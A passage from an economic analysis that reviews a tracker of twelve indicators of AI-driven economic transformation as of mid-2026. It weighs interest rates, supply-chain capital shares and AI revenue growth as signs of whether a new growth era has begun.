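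For each indicator, the researchers simulate how it might have fluctuated after 2019 if its underlying level had stayed where it was in 2010. A current value in the top 20% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one in the top 5% counts as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026 the results were:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
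| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software compared with research |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; total energy use; two measures of how much production relies on capital along the whole supply chain |

Six of the 12 indicators are in the top 20%, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. However, several of them measure nearly the same thing, and the 2010 baseline means that an indicator can score well just by continuing an old trend. Both of the strong results are continuing upward trends of this kind. The Lab itself sees "no decisive evidence of transformation".

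Interest rates may be the least informative of the mild results. An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker rated them neutral. Rates can rise when people expect to be much richer soon, because they have less reason to save and borrowers must pay them more interest. But central banks have also been raising rates to fight inflation, and governments are borrowing heavily, which also tends to push rates up.

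Supply-chain measures deserve more attention than they get. They trace each dollar spent on a product back through all its suppliers to measure how much pays for machines and other capital instead of labour. If that share reached 100%, machines could make more machines without any human work, which is the condition that most models of explosive growth rely on. In electronics, where one might expect a rise first, the share is flat or falling slightly, which is the clearest evidence so far that machines have not started making more machines without human work.

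### Observations that would separate the two views

| Observation | Points towards |
|---|---|
| AI revenue keeps doubling every year until it passes 1% of world output | A new era |
| Electronics production needs steadily less labour along its whole supply chain | A new era |
| World growth exceeds 6% for several years without a slump to recover from | A new era |
| AI revenue slows to the pace of the economy while still well below 1% of output | No new era |
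| Chip rental prices collapse because data centres stand idle | No new era |
| Investment booms, interest rates rise and more workers use AI | Either |
| American productivity grows by 2% to 3% a year | Either |

None of the observations in the first three rows has been made yet, though AI revenue grew fast enough in early 2026 to be on track. Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI are far too short a period to establish the fourth. Even a long slowdown in revenue would not necessarily mean weak demand, because companies might be cutting prices while the amount of work AI does keeps growing. Productivity in the industries that use AI would help show whether price cuts or weak demand caused the slowdown.

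If AI revenue is 0.05% of world output at the end of 2026 and its share doubles every year, it will reach 1.6% by the end of 2031, or about $2 trillion a year in today's prices. World output would still grow by less than 4% that year. Revenue should therefore show whether AI is on this path several years before total output can.
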